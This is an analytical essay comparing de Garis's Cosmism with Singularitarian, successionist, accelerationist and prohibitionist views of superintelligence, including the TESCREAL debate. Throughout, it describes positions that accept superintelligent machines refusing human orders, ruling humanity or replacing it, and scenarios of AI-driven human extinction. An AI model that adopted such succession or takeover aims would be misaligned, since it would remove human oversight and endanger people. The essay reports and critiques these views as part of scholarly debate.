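The latest dated evidence of de Garis's views is *Are We the Bootloader for Superintelligence?*, the Lifeboat Foundation's June 2026 notice of a 90-minute interview with him. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to a larger one.) According to its summary, he remains torn between the grandeur of posthuman intelligence and its danger. Current AI systems impress him so much that he treats them almost as intellectual companions, but he still doubts that people can guarantee long-term control over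 machines that keep improving themselves. The interview also covered cyborgs, but the summary does not report that he recommends becoming one.

### What each side accepts about extinction

De Garis's Cosmists accept the risk that artilects will kill everyone, whereas Vinge, Kurzweil and the later activists do not think building them would justify human extinction.

The activists' position would allow biological humans to disappear by choice. In the version of his essay published by IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, Goertzel says the Institute fears an "involuntary end" for the human race, and Muehlhauser told him that "involuntary death" is bad. If everyone freely chose to become something else and survived the change, no biological humans would be left, but nobody would have died involuntarily. De Garis's Cosmist accepts the risk that people will die against their will. The Terrans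 reject both outcomes because they want humans to remain human.

De Garis argues that anyone who builds artilects accepts the risk. By that reasoning Kurzweil accepts it too, since he opposes broad limits on technology even though he thinks nobody can control a superintelligence. The Singularity Institute also accepted some risk when it planned to build a superintelligence. So willingness to take some risk does not distinguish the Cosmists.

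De Garis and the Singularitarians differ more clearly in what would make them stop. If the chance of extinction were one in three now, but a century of research would reduce it to one in a thousand, the later activists would wait. Kurzweil would find waiting painful because people alive today would die before they could merge with machines, but he would also have a strong reason not to gamble with their lives. A Cosmist could wait too, since a century hardly matters in a universe billions of years old.

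If research could never bring the chance below one in three, the activists would never build the machine. A committed Cosmist would build it eventually, because otherwise humanity would never create an artilect. De Garis describes himself as torn and might not build it.

### Four possible futures

The table compares the positions on four outcomes. In the first, humans die out against their will, and in the third, the superintelligence helps people without replacing them. The activists are those who adopted the aim of Friendly AI. The young Yudkowsky would have accepted the first outcome if he had believed the machines really were something greater. A verdict marked "inferred" follows from a position's other claims, but its supporters have not stated it in this form.

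De Garis's Cosmists and Kurzweil would probably both welcome a future in which everyone merges with machines, and both would oppose a permanent ban, so someone who considered only those two cases could easily take them for allies.

| Outcome | De Garis's Cosmism | Vinge | Yudkowsky-style activists | Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines flourish and humans die out | A calamity, but better than never building artilects (inferred) | Among the bad outcomes he feared | Failure | Failure (inferred) |
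| Everyone merges | Success, because artilects exist (inferred) | Close to the best case he can imagine, though it troubles him | Good if people choose it and keep what they value (inferred) | Success, and roughly what he expects |
| A safe superintelligence serves humans | Failure, because a machine that obeys people is not an artilect (inferred) | Welcome, but he doubts that the controls would last (inferred) | Success, if it also respects other minds | Good but incomplete, because people would remain limited (inferred) |
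| Building it is banned for good | A "cosmic tragedy" | Rivals would break the ban | A loss if permanent (inferred), though MIRI now wants a halt under present conditions | Wrong, because people would lose the benefits (inferred) |

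## How the two labels came to be merged

De Garis and the Singularitarians appeared in the same films and publications, so outsiders often took them for a single movement. Each label also had several meanings. Later, scholars and critics deliberately grouped the two positions in arguments that did not depend on either side's views about human survival.

### Goertzel, Humanity+ and the Singularity name

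Goertzel connected the two camps more than anyone else. He held posts at the Singularity Institute and Humanity+, and he co-edited the conference volume that contains de Garis's paper on the artilect war. He also held a research post at Xiamen University in China, where de Garis ran an artificial-brain laboratory. In 2009 they organised a summer school on AGI there, and they later co-wrote a survey of artificial-brain projects. They could do all this work without agreeing about human survival.

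Humanity+ published futurists of many kinds. Its press brought out *A Cosmist Manifesto* and later *Between Ape and Artilect*, which includes Goertzel's conversations with de Garis. Its magazine printed the 2012 essay in which de Garis attacked the transhumanists and fell out with them. Someone who saw the Humanity+ name on all three could easily take them for the work of one movement.

Barry Ptolemy's documentary *Transcendent Man* (2009) is about Kurzweil, but de Garis and Goertzel also appear in it. De Garis repeats the warning he gave on the BBC three years earlier, and the film could mislead viewers in the same way.

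Kurzweil and Goertzel both spoke at the Singularity Summits, which the Singularity Institute held from 2006 to 2012. In 2008 Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded Singularity University, which taught executives and others about fast-moving technologies. At the end of 2012, shortly before it became MIRI, the Institute sold its name and the summit to the university. The university had never adopted the activists' programme, but it now owned their best-known name.

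Appearing at the same event is weak evidence that speakers agree, since organisers often invite people who disagree with each other for that reason, as the BBC did. But audiences remember who appeared together more easily than which outcomes each speaker would accept as good.

### Two words with three meanings each

A Cosmist may follow Fedorov, Goertzel or de Garis. A Singularitarian may be someone who believes in the Singularity (the oldest sense), an activist for a beneficial one, or, in Kurzweil's sense, anyone who has thought about what it means for their own life. A claim about how Cosmists relate to Singularitarians can therefore have nine meanings, some true and some false. De Garis roughly fits the oldest sense, because he thinks artilects would set off an intelligence explosion. Goertzel fits Kurzweil's sense. An activist who will accept only Friendly AI cannot be a Cosmist in de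 Garis's sense.

Some writers have blurred these meanings while trying to explain them. Goertzel relied on a definition of de Garis's Cosmism that left out the risk of extermination. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay in the magazine *Asterisk*, Ozy Brennan calls Cosmism "a near-synonym to extropianism" and defines Extropianism as the belief that people should settle space and "create or become" many kinds of posthuman minds. De Garis assigns those two aims to separate camps, with Cosmists wanting to create artilects and Cyborgs wanting to become them.

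### Geraci's comparison with religion

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, grouped de Garis and Kurzweil together in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) because he found that their popular books, like those of Moravec and others, follow the same pattern as ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. Both groups of writers divide the world sharply into good and bad, feel out of place in the present world, expect a new one to replace it, and promise new and better bodies to those who will live there. In the AI version, machines and minds are good, mortal flesh is bad, and the new bodies are robotic or virtual.

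De Garis's "scientific religion", with artilects as its gods, supports much of this comparison. His contempt for ordinary human concerns is a fair example of feeling out of place.

The promise of new bodies fits Kurzweil much better than de Garis. In the Book of Revelation, the faithful live in the new Jerusalem, and Kurzweil's readers can hope for something similar from the merger with machines. De Garis's Cosmists would build the new world without any assurance that they could enter it, though his Cyborgs are closer to the religious pattern.

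Geraci was comparing the form of these stories, so he could reasonably group writers who disagree about who survives. Stories with a similar form can still express different beliefs. A Terran pamphlet about artilects would also describe two opposed camps and an approaching catastrophe, but a Terran would want to prevent the artilects de Garis hopes to build.

### The argument behind TESCREAL

The best-known reason for grouping the labels comes from Gebru and Torres, who use the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, Singularitarianism, Cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Rationalism here means the community around the website LessWrong, which tries to improve how people reason. Effective altruists use evidence and calculation to do as much good as they can, and longtermists give great moral weight to the far future. In the Truthdig article *The Acronym Behind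 Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres explains that the acronym began as a way to avoid repeating seven long names.

The journal *First Monday* published Gebru and Torres's full argument in April 2024. They drew on the writings of leading figures, journalists' investigations of who funds whom, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism, according to Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. The argument has these steps:

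1. Transhumanism grew out of the eugenics movement.
2. The other six ideologies grew out of transhumanism or one another, and many of the same people shaped them.
3. All seven combine hopes of utopia with fears of apocalypse, and discriminatory attitudes from the older eugenics are common among their supporters.
4. People close to these ideologies founded and funded the leading efforts to build AGI, so the ideologies drive the race.
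5. AGI has no defined use, so nobody can test properly whether it is safe, and the attempt to build it already harms people.
6. Researchers should therefore build systems with a clear and limited purpose instead.

Transhumanism is linked to eugenics through Julian Huxley, who gave it its name and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Gebru and Torres distinguish two waves of eugenics. The first began with the Victorian scientist Francis Galton, whose followers tried to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. The second began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it conceivable to improve people within one generation. Supporters of the second wave say they have left the old prejudices behind, but Gebru and Torres doubt this and quote offensive statements by several of them.

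This history fits de Garis's Cosmism poorly in one respect, because he does not argue for artilects as a way to improve humans. But Gebru and Torres also criticise ranking people by intelligence, and de Garis's diehard Cosmists go further than most when they measure an artilect's worth in human lives. A critic who thinks intelligence is a bad measure of worth has a stronger case against those Cosmists than against people who want to live longer.

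Torres compares the ideologies to suburbs that have grown together until nobody can see the boundaries between them. The Extropian mailing list is good evidence for this, since Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Goertzel all took part in it before they became associated with different movements.

The evidence of discriminatory attitudes varies much more between the ideologies. Globaia, a data-visualisation group, has published a simplified version of the 2024 paper with a note on the lineage of each ideology. The note on Extropianism cites messages from 1996 in which leading figures ranked races by intelligence. The note on effective altruism describes a system for scoring people that took their IQ into account. The note on Singularitarianism cites a paper in which Bostrom worried that less intelligent people were having more children, although Globaia does not list him among the leading Singularitarians.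 The note on Cosmism has no such example. It cites Goertzel's aim of creating "transhuman AGI", which concerns machines.

Torres concedes in Truthdig that Microsoft and Google want profit, but argues that profit only partly explains the AGI race. Early investments are the best evidence for this, because they came before anyone could be sure of a return. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Skype and two institutes concerned with existential risk, invested early in DeepMind. The argument is weaker today, because AI products now earn so much that companies would have reason to continue without any of the seven ideologies. According to Jaiswal, Gebru and Torres also acknowledge that many people who work on AGI do not hold these views.

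The fifth step is independent of the earlier ones, because what the builders believe, and who taught it to them, does not affect whether a general system can be tested adequately. The abstract of the paper, reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, contrasts AGI with systems built for specific applications, which engineers can evaluate in standard ways. Someone who tests a translation program can list the languages it must handle, but no such list exists for a machine meant to do everything. Developers can still test a general system for particular dangers, such as whether it will help someone make a weapon, though Gebru and Torres hold that such tests can never be enough.

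### Which Singularitarianism, and whose Cosmism?

Writers on TESCREAL define its S and its C in noticeably different ways.

| Source | Singularitarianism | Cosmism |
|---|---|---|
| Truthdig | The Singularity will help to bring about a techno-utopian future | Goertzel's programme of merging, uploading and "spacetime engineering" |
| Globaia, simplifying the 2024 paper | Self-improving AI will surpass people, who will merge with machines | Goertzel's programme, dated to 2010 |
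| Brennan | Humans will create a superhuman intelligence in the medium-term future | Nearly the same as Extropianism |

Torres's definition of Singularitarianism fits Kurzweil but excludes Vinge, who did not expect a utopia. Globaia's definition combines three ideas that Yudkowsky had assigned to rival schools: runaway improvement of AI, a merger, and change too fast to understand. Brennan's definition is only a forecast, close to the word's original meaning in 1991. None of the three definitions requires people to work for a beneficial Singularity, which is what Yudkowsky's activists meant by the word from 2000.

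The C in TESCREAL refers to Goertzel's Cosmism. In Truthdig, Torres illustrates it only with quotations from Goertzel's manifesto, and Goertzel is the only Cosmist whom Globaia names. In an interview with Tribune (2025), Torres distinguishes a nineteenth-century form of Cosmism, concerned with space and resurrection, from a modern form that Goertzel introduced. Torres calls the modern form "just transhumanism plus some other ideas" and leaves de Garis out of this account.

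That choice makes sense if the aim is to trace a line from transhumanism to today's AI industry, since Goertzel popularised the term "artificial general intelligence" and took part in the transhumanist movement. But it also means that nothing Gebru and Torres show about their C is evidence of what de Garis's Cosmists believe. When Torres quotes Goertzel's conviction about merging with technology in Truthdig, the quotation stops before Goertzel adds that some people will remain human.

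*TESCREAL*, a later reference article by Torres, extends the account of Cosmism's origins. Its abstract traces the movement to nineteenth-century Russian Cosmism as well as twentieth-century eugenics. Fedorov did anticipate much of what transhumanists hope for, but the shared name and Goertzel's brief remarks on Tsiolkovsky are not enough to show that the Russians influenced him.

### The critics of the acronym

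Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected jokingly that he had never met a cosmist, but Cosmism's place in the acronym is a real weakness. Globaia names four or five leading figures for most of the ideologies, two for Singularitarianism and only one, Goertzel, for Cosmism. Bostrom appears under four headings and Yudkowsky under three, so these two men alone link most of the ideologies. Goertzel appears only under Cosmism, though the accompanying note also calls him a transhumanist and a participant in Extropianism. Cosmism's connection to the rest therefore depends almost entirely on his career.

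Brennan's more serious objection is that Torres confuses the premises of a debate with the beliefs of the people in it. A medieval peasant would notice that Republicans and Democrats, who seem to agree on very little, both want citizens to choose their leaders by voting, think people may criticise those in power, and expect the same laws to apply to everyone. Likewise, Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, but both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI is among the most important technologies, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars.

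Brennan thinks TESCREAL is a useful name for these premises because outsiders may not know about them. But it is a mistake to treat TESCREAL as one ideology and assume that anyone who accepts part of it accepts the rest. Some effective altruists, for example, worry about advanced AI without wanting to become posthuman.

Gebru and Torres partly answer this. The note accompanying Globaia's version of their paper warns that not everyone associated with these ideologies believes everything in the descriptions. However, a reader could easily forget that warning when reading Torres's article in Truthdig, which describes the seven ideologies as something like "a single entity extended across time" and refers repeatedly to a TESCREAL community with aims of its own.

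Torres also replies to the point about Yudkowsky and Andreessen. Effective altruists mostly want caution with AI and "effective accelerationists" want speed, but Torres considers their visions of the future "more or less identical", a phrase quoted in *The TESCREAL Bundle* from DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded. On this view, the two sides are arguing about how to reach the same future. That may well be true of people who all want human descendants to fill the galaxy, but it doesn't apply to someone who would be content if the galaxy filled up with artilects that had killed their makers.

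Brennan also argues that the dispute between Torres and the longtermists is really about facts. People who think AI could cause human extinction within 30 years will worry about AI, and people who do not will worry more about climate change. This argument applies less well to Cosmism, because a Terran and one of de Garis's Cosmists could agree on every date and probability and still disagree about whether to build artilects.

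Eli Sennesh and James Hughes, writing for IEET, called TESCREAL a left-wing conspiracy theory that combines philosophies with incompatible tenets. Hughes was a leading transhumanist, and *Asterisk*, which published Brennan, has ties to effective altruism. Torres is not neutral either, having worked as a longtermist philosopher before turning against the movement. Calling TESCREAL a conspiracy theory goes too far, since movements can grow together without a secret plan. The incompatible tenets are a problem for the claim that the ideologies share a doctrine, but not for a claim about their history, because people who argue with each other for thirty years can easily end up contradicting each other.

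The philosopher Seth Lazar found the account "highly polemical" and said that it ignores other strands in the history of AI. Torres replied that being polemical is "in the eye of the beholder", which addresses the complaint about tone but not the one about history. Researchers who met at Dartmouth College in 1956 already hoped to simulate every feature of human intelligence, and Good described his ultraintelligent machine in 1965. The wish to build a general intelligence is therefore older than the Extropians, though the Extropians' influence may still explain why some wealthy people funded it.

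### Common ancestry and common doctrine

Evidence that these ideologies have a common history, with many of the same founders, funders and meeting places, does not establish that their supporters believe the same things. Even one person can hold opposing views at different times. In 2000 Yudkowsky wanted to speed up the development of superintelligence, but in 2025 he wanted an international agreement to stop it.

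The Extropian list and Goertzel's job at the Singularity Institute are strong evidence that Singularitarianism and Goertzel's Cosmism share a history. The evidence is weak for de Garis's Cosmism. He used the word "Cosmist" before the list existed, and nothing in his account of its origin suggests that it came from the Extropians. He met the others later, and worked and debated with them.

Cosmists and Singularitarians also share some beliefs. De Garis and Kurzweil would probably both accept the premises that Brennan finds behind Yudkowsky's quarrel with Andreessen. Together, these premises form a worldview that most people do not hold. But they do not settle whether building a superintelligence is worth the risk of human extinction, the question de Garis uses to define a Cosmist.

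Torres makes the two claims harder to separate by defining "TESCREAList" in two ways in the same Truthdig article. At first it means someone who endorses most or all of the seven ideologies in the bundle. Most of seven is at least four, so any two TESCREALists must share at least one. Later it means anyone "linked to" more than one of the ideologies. Under this looser definition, two TESCREALists may have none in common. One might be a Cosmist and an Extropian, and the other an effective altruist and a longtermist. Being linked to a view is also less than endorsing it, since speaking at a conference or taking a grant could count as a link.

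A survey would help to settle how much doctrine these people share. In *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, an interview with Torres, R. U. Sirius asked whether many people accept the whole TESCREAL bundle, and planned to poll readers and veteran transhumanists. Sirius had edited Humanity+'s magazine, and the interview appeared in *Mindplex*, which belongs to Goertzel's circle of companies. A poll of such readers would show what one corner of the movement thinks, but little about the views of AI engineers, many of whom, as Brennan notes, have never heard of any of the seven ideologies.

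Researchers have nevertheless used the acronym as the name of a real movement. For example, *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness and AI safety, uses it to describe the intellectual roots of the whole field of AI safety, and claims that most supporters of the bundle share the dream of a superintelligence "rational beyond human ability". Gebru and Torres's evidence of shared origins is not enough to support this claim about doctrine, which also requires evidence of what those people believe.

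### Why an opponent of superintelligence might group them

De Garis expected his opponents to group people in much the same way. In his scenario, the Terrans count the Cyborgs as Cosmists because the Terrans care whether artilects will exist, and both groups would bring them into existence.

This is a reasonable way to classify people for anyone who opposes superintelligence altogether and wants to know who is trying to build it, who funds the work and who would resist a ban. On those questions de Garis, Goertzel, Kurzweil and the early Singularity Institute were on the same side, and some of them helped one another. Discoveries by people who insist on a friendly machine are also just as useful to developers who do not care whether it is friendly.

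Good intentions can even speed up the race to build AGI. The early Institute hurried partly because it feared disaster. *Whose Safety?* makes this criticism of the TESCREAL movement as a whole, arguing that the threat of apocalypse has spurred its members to develop AGI first.

The outcomes may also look alike to an opponent. Torres told Jacobin (2025) that many Silicon Valley leaders want superintelligent digital beings to replace biological humans, which Torres regards as a preference for human extinction. Kurzweil would object that people who merge with machines survive. But an opponent who wants humans to remain biological can accept that merging is far less cruel than extermination and still oppose both.

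Brennan comes close to conceding this in a criticism of Torres. Brennan says that Torres can dismiss all the TESCREALists together because Torres has called for an end to technological innovation, whereas everyone else has to consider their ideas one at a time. But people can reject superintelligence without rejecting technology in general. Gebru and Torres's paper recommends building AI systems with a limited purpose, and de Garis's Terrans would keep their household robots.

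The grouping stops being useful to an opponent when it hides a possible ally. MIRI now campaigns for a halt to superintelligence development, and a Terran who dismissed it because of the S in TESCREAL would turn away people who want the same treaty. The alliance might not last, since MIRI objects to building superintelligence under present conditions and might drop its opposition if somebody showed that a superintelligence would be safe.

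## What goes wrong when the two are treated as one

An opponent of superintelligence can accurately group together everyone who wants to build it, because they share that goal. But it is a mistake to attribute one member's other beliefs to the whole group. Most of the claims below are true of at least one member.

### "Singularitarians accept human extinction"

Treating Cosmism and Singularitarianism as one can lead critics to claim that Singularitarians accept human extinction. Yudkowsky did accept it in 1998, and his 2000 definition of a Singularitarian left room for others who did. But the claim is wrong about Kurzweil, who expects people to live on as part of the machines, and about Yudkowsky now that he campaigns for a halt to AI development. Critics who rely on it argue against a view that neither man holds, and they overlook the harder question for Kurzweil of whether a person survives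 when their brain supplies a millionth of their thinking.

The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* makes a milder version of the mistake. It counts Yudkowsky and Soares among AI "enthusiasts", in Kant's sense of people who see spirits, while granting that they dislike where AI is going. The writer cannot forget which community their book came from, but that has no bearing on whether its argument is sound. The essay's better objection is that whether a machine really wants anything matters for predicting what it will do. Yudkowsky and Soares treat whether the chess program Stockfish "wants" to win as a question about the word's definition. They are right about chess, since the human loses either way. A critic can still ask whether a machine without wants would pursue one goal through every kind of situation, as Stockfish does within a single game.

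### "Cosmists promise personal immortality"

Goertzel's Cosmists expect "an indefinite lifespan" for "those who choose to leave biology behind", according to a conviction that Globaia quotes. De Garis's Cosmists, unlike his Cyborgs, build something immortal but stay mortal themselves. In his 2001 draft, de Garis doubted that he would live to see a godlike machine. His 2008 paper reprints a quotation from 2000 in which he says, "At least I will die peacefully in my bed."

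Treating Cosmism and Singularitarianism as one encourages critics to attribute both to a fear of death. The Dish's *Tech Transcendentalism* (2011) quotes a definition of the Singularity as the moment when robots become transcendently intelligent and people upload their minds as a result. By that definition, every believer expects to escape death. Fear of death may be a fair guess about Kurzweil, who hopes to live until the Singularity, but it does not explain the views of Hugo de Garis, who expects artilects to arrive after his death and fears for his grandchildren.

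### "Anyone who expects a Singularity welcomes it"

Vinge expected the Singularity and feared it, and some people who build AI now feel the same. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) recalls a conversation in San Francisco with a man who works at one of the big AI laboratories. He expected a superintelligence to rule humanity permanently. He said this was "not my preferred outcome", but he thought nobody could stop it, and he was more afraid that everyone would die. Teslo found little optimism among the people who seemed to know most, many of whom put the chance of human extinction at 10 per cent or higher. These are her impressions after only three weeks of living in the city, not the results of a survey.

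Some people forecast superintelligence but do not want it. A critic who counts them as supporters will overestimate how many people want superintelligence. The critic also cannot dismiss their forecast as wishful thinking.

### "Work on safe AI is a cover for succession"

Some people who worry about AI safety openly say they would accept machines as humanity's heirs. In Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?*, the Rationalist writer Scott Alexander says he would be more willing to accept AIs as successors if they were clearly distinct individuals, and he also considers whether they would have art, philosophy and curiosity. He points out that even a machine that wanted only paperclips would study physics to make more of them. Such a machine could understand the universe as well as de Garis could want and still lack what Alexander hopes for in a successor.

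*Why I am not a successionist* rejects the idea of a better successor and complains that "a large fraction" of the safety community endorses it, but this is an impression not supported by a count. Even if it is accurate, calling safety work "cover" misdescribes researchers who want humans to stay in charge, and it gives critics an excuse not to ask whether the researchers' methods work. A test that reveals when a machine is lying would be as useful to a Terran with a household robot as to someone who hopes machines will eventually take humanity's place.

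### "Someone who predicts a war over AI wants one"

De Garis dreads the war he predicts, but some readers may mistake his forecast for a threat. Torres now risks being misread in the same way. In *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026), Torres considers what might happen if a tiny minority tried to hand the world to machines that almost none of its 8.3 billion people want. Torres calls this a hypothesis, not a recommendation, and advocates only "debate and persuasion".

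Torres describes two very unequal sides, whereas de Garis's audiences split roughly in half. Someone who wants to prevent a war needs to know which account is more accurate, and treating either forecaster as a warmonger does not help them find out.

### "Refuting Kurzweil's curves refutes Cosmism"

De Garis's handheld artilect would process bits 10²⁴ times as fast as a brain, which is about 80 doublings. Those doublings would take a little over a century if computing power keeps doubling every sixteen months, as Kurzweil's figures since 2005 suggest, and eight centuries if the doubling time stretches to ten years. That delay would make Kurzweil's date of 2045 wrong and end his hope of living to see the Singularity, but it would hardly matter to a Cosmist who thinks in billions of years and asks whether humanity should ever build an artilect.

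A technical objection would defeat Cosmism only if it showed that artilects are impossible to build. Otherwise the critic has to argue about what an artilect is worth, and winning that argument would not refute the forecast. Even if a Terran proved that no artilect is worth a single human life, a company that already agreed could go on building one.

### Succession

The closest current comparison to de Garis's Cosmism is "AI successionism". *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) quotes a definition by the journalist Sigal Samuel, in which successionists think AI is humanity's "rightful heir" and that people should hand the world over to it, even if humans then go extinct. Successionists believe AIs could become morally better than people. De Garis's Cosmist accepts the same risk without that belief, so proof that artilects would be cruel should change a successionist's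 mind but might not change a Cosmist's.

The computer scientist Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training programs through rewards, thinks succession is inevitable. In 2025 he gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel an argument in four steps:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
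3. They will go beyond the human level to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that AI, or humans augmented by AI, will succeed present-day humans. His premises include that there is no consensus on how to run the world and that the most intelligent beings gain power over time. Patel accepted every step of the argument. But countries can agree on one restriction without agreeing on how to run the world. For example, none has tested a nuclear weapon in the atmosphere since 1980. The premise about power also describes humans and chimpanzees better than it describes human politics, since the cleverest people seldom govern.

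Like de Garis, Sutton judges the change from the "point of view of the universe". He sees the arrival of designed beings as one of the universe's great stages, after stars, planets and life, and thinks people should be proud of it. He does not tell Patel that it would be worth human extinction, and he wants change to be voluntary. His forecast makes that difficult, because people who refuse augmentation would still have to live in a world where AI holds the power.

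Neither label covers Sutton's view of whether the successors would be human. Kurzweil argues that they would be, while Sutton says people can choose to see them as offspring or as strangers. Patel replied that kinship would not be reassuring in itself, since Nazis were human and people would still worry about handing power to a future generation of them. He wanted AI to have dependable values, much as parents want their children to. Sutton asked whether there are any universal values to teach.

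Dan Faggella, who works in AI market research, wants people to choose their replacement carefully. The page for *Benjamin Bratton*, an episode of his podcast, describes his aim as asking how to "define and create a worthy successor". Shapiro (2026) writes in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* that Faggella believes in a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside. If so, he shares de Garis's belief that something greater than humanity should exist, and goes further by planning for humans to give way.

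But Faggella wants only a worthy successor. His conversation with the journalist Robert Wright, *AI After Us* (Wright, 2026), covers two traits that such a successor needs and some kinds of succession to avoid. A machine can be powerful enough to be an artilect without being worthy. Like the activists for Friendly AI, Faggella cares about the machine's character, although they wanted the machine to be good for humans.

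Two shorter statements come close to Cosmism. Teslo quotes the essayist Ginevra Lily Davis, who writes that "man evolved to mine the silicon" and calls humans an intermediary step, much as de Garis calls them a stepping stone. In October 2026 Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Teslo thinks Musk has come to accept succession, and several people whom Torres quotes read the post the same way. Musk does make a value judgment, since he counts the spread of superintelligence as humanity's success. But he doesn't say what happens to the humans, and his metaphor doesn't imply that they disappear, because a bootloader usually stays on the computer after handing over control.

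### Accelerationism

"Accelerationism", like "Cosmism", covers people with different values. Science and Culture's *"Accelerating" Toward a Post-Human Future, and Loving It* (2026) discusses the British philosopher Nick Land, who thinks capitalism leads to human extinction and an artificial superintelligence. De Garis's Cosmist would risk that outcome, but Land describes a process that runs by itself, whereas de Garis wants humanity to choose.

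Effective accelerationism is a newer movement among technologists. Science and Culture takes its definition of the movement from Grokipedia, which is a weak source for what members believe because it is a machine-written encyclopedia. By this definition, members want AI to advance without constraint in order to reach superintelligence and solve "existential challenges". People could support this programme for the sake of humans or of machines.

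Science and Culture also links the investor Marc Andreessen to "some form of accelerationism". Brennan reports that his reasons are about helping humans. Andreessen believes AI will be the most beneficial invention in history, and he blames people who delay it for the deaths of hungry people and sick children whom it could have helped. Someone who wants AI for the sake of sick children would have to stop pursuing it if it turned out likely to kill them, but a committed Cosmist would not have to.

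### Merger

The views of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, can be compared with Kurzweil's. In his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wrote that the takeoff had started. He expected some people to connect themselves to machines and many others to live much as before. Torres reports that Altman thinks people can survive superintelligence only by merging with it, and that he signed up with the company Nectome to have his brain digitised if he dies first.

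This hope of surviving as a pattern in a machine is Kurzweil's, not a Cosmist's. But if merging is the only way to survive, people who refuse face the danger that Terrans fear, and they can't rely on Kurzweil's promise that superhuman minds will look after them. Altman also runs a company that is trying to build the machines, so he is partly forecasting the results of his own decisions.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives a more guarded forecast. In the passages that Torres quotes, he says that AI might greatly lengthen human lives and perhaps make it possible to increase human intelligence. He adds that digital copies of human minds "might someday help humanity transcend its physical limitations", though they carry risks. These predictions overlap with Kurzweil's, but in them Amodei does not say that anyone should merge with machines. Torres adds that transcendence is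 "the ultimate end-goal", which treats a forecast as a goal, though a doctor could make the same forecast and want only the medical benefits.

### Handing over control

Teslo describes a view called "handoverism", in which humans survive but let AI decide their future. She cites an essay by Alexander, who would let a godlike AI arrange the world as it saw fit once people were satisfied that it fully shared their values. She doubts people could ever establish that it did, and asks how most of humanity would consent to such a regime.

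Handoverism combines de Garis's belief that a superintelligence will not take orders with the activists' demand that it be good to humans first, and neither label fits the result. People would keep their lives and bodies but lose their say in where civilisation goes, so a Terran who cared about human rule would object even if nobody died.

Torres quotes Alexander saying that a permanent ban on smarter-than-human AI would leave humanity in "permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". Alexander objects because of what humans would lose. De Garis's Cosmist also considers such a ban a tragedy, but because artilects would never exist.

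### Prohibition

The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter from October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only after scientists broadly agree that the work can be done safely and controllably, and only with strong public support. A person could sign because they want superintelligence later or because they hope those conditions are never met. De Garis's Terrans, who accept no risk at all, would want a permanent ban.

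Yudkowsky and Torres also want work on superintelligence to stop, although Torres rejects the whole posthuman future it might bring. Brennan reports that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one.

According to Brennan, Torres criticises Yudkowsky for supporting a treaty that would permit military strikes on countries developing AI, including nuclear powers. Brennan replies that Torres's moratorium would also need some threat of force. Yudkowsky is willing to risk war, as the Terrans are, but they plan a surprise attack on people they already regard as enemies. Under a treaty, a country would know the terms and could avoid an attack by keeping to them.

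### One sentence taken apart

In the article on successionism, Torres describes the TESCREAL movement "as a whole" as "intimately bound up with a pro-extinctionist outlook". This description covers both Singularitarians and Cosmists. Elsewhere, Torres more carefully distinguishes creating or becoming a posthuman species from replacing humanity with it, and allows that someone could in theory want the first without the second. But Torres thinks replacement would follow anyway, because posthumans would have no reason to keep useless humans who use up resources.

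"Bound up with" could therefore mean any of these claims:

- **Forecast:** if posthumans come to rule the world, biological humans will die out, even if the builders want them to stay.
- **Value:** it would be good, or at least acceptable, for posthumans to replace biological humans.
- **Programme:** people in the movement are working to create the posthumans.

Believing the forecast does not make someone a pro-extinctionist, since Torres believes it and is appalled by it. Someone who builds a superintelligence and wrongly expects humans to live beside it may be reckless, but they do not favour extinction. To support the forecast, Torres needs evidence about what posthumans would want. Showing that humans would be useless to them is not quite enough, because people keep nature reserves on land they could farm. But those reserves are small compared with the wilderness people have destroyed,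 so the comparison is not very reassuring.

The value claim requires evidence about each person. Torres has some, including Yudkowsky's remark wondering whether humans are "kind of too sad in some ways" to keep around. Davis's essay adds evidence only about Davis. Altman's wish to merge counts only if "extinction" includes people who choose to change and live on in another form. Torres includes them because the biological species would disappear, but most readers who see "pro-extinctionist" will think of people dying against their will.

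The programme claim is false of the movement "as a whole", since MIRI is campaigning for a halt. But it is easy to support for the companies that say they are building superintelligence, and it gives Torres a stronger argument, which is that they are risking the lives of billions of people who never agreed to it. Torres can make this argument without showing what anyone privately hopes will become of humanity, and it applies equally to a builder who wants every human to survive.
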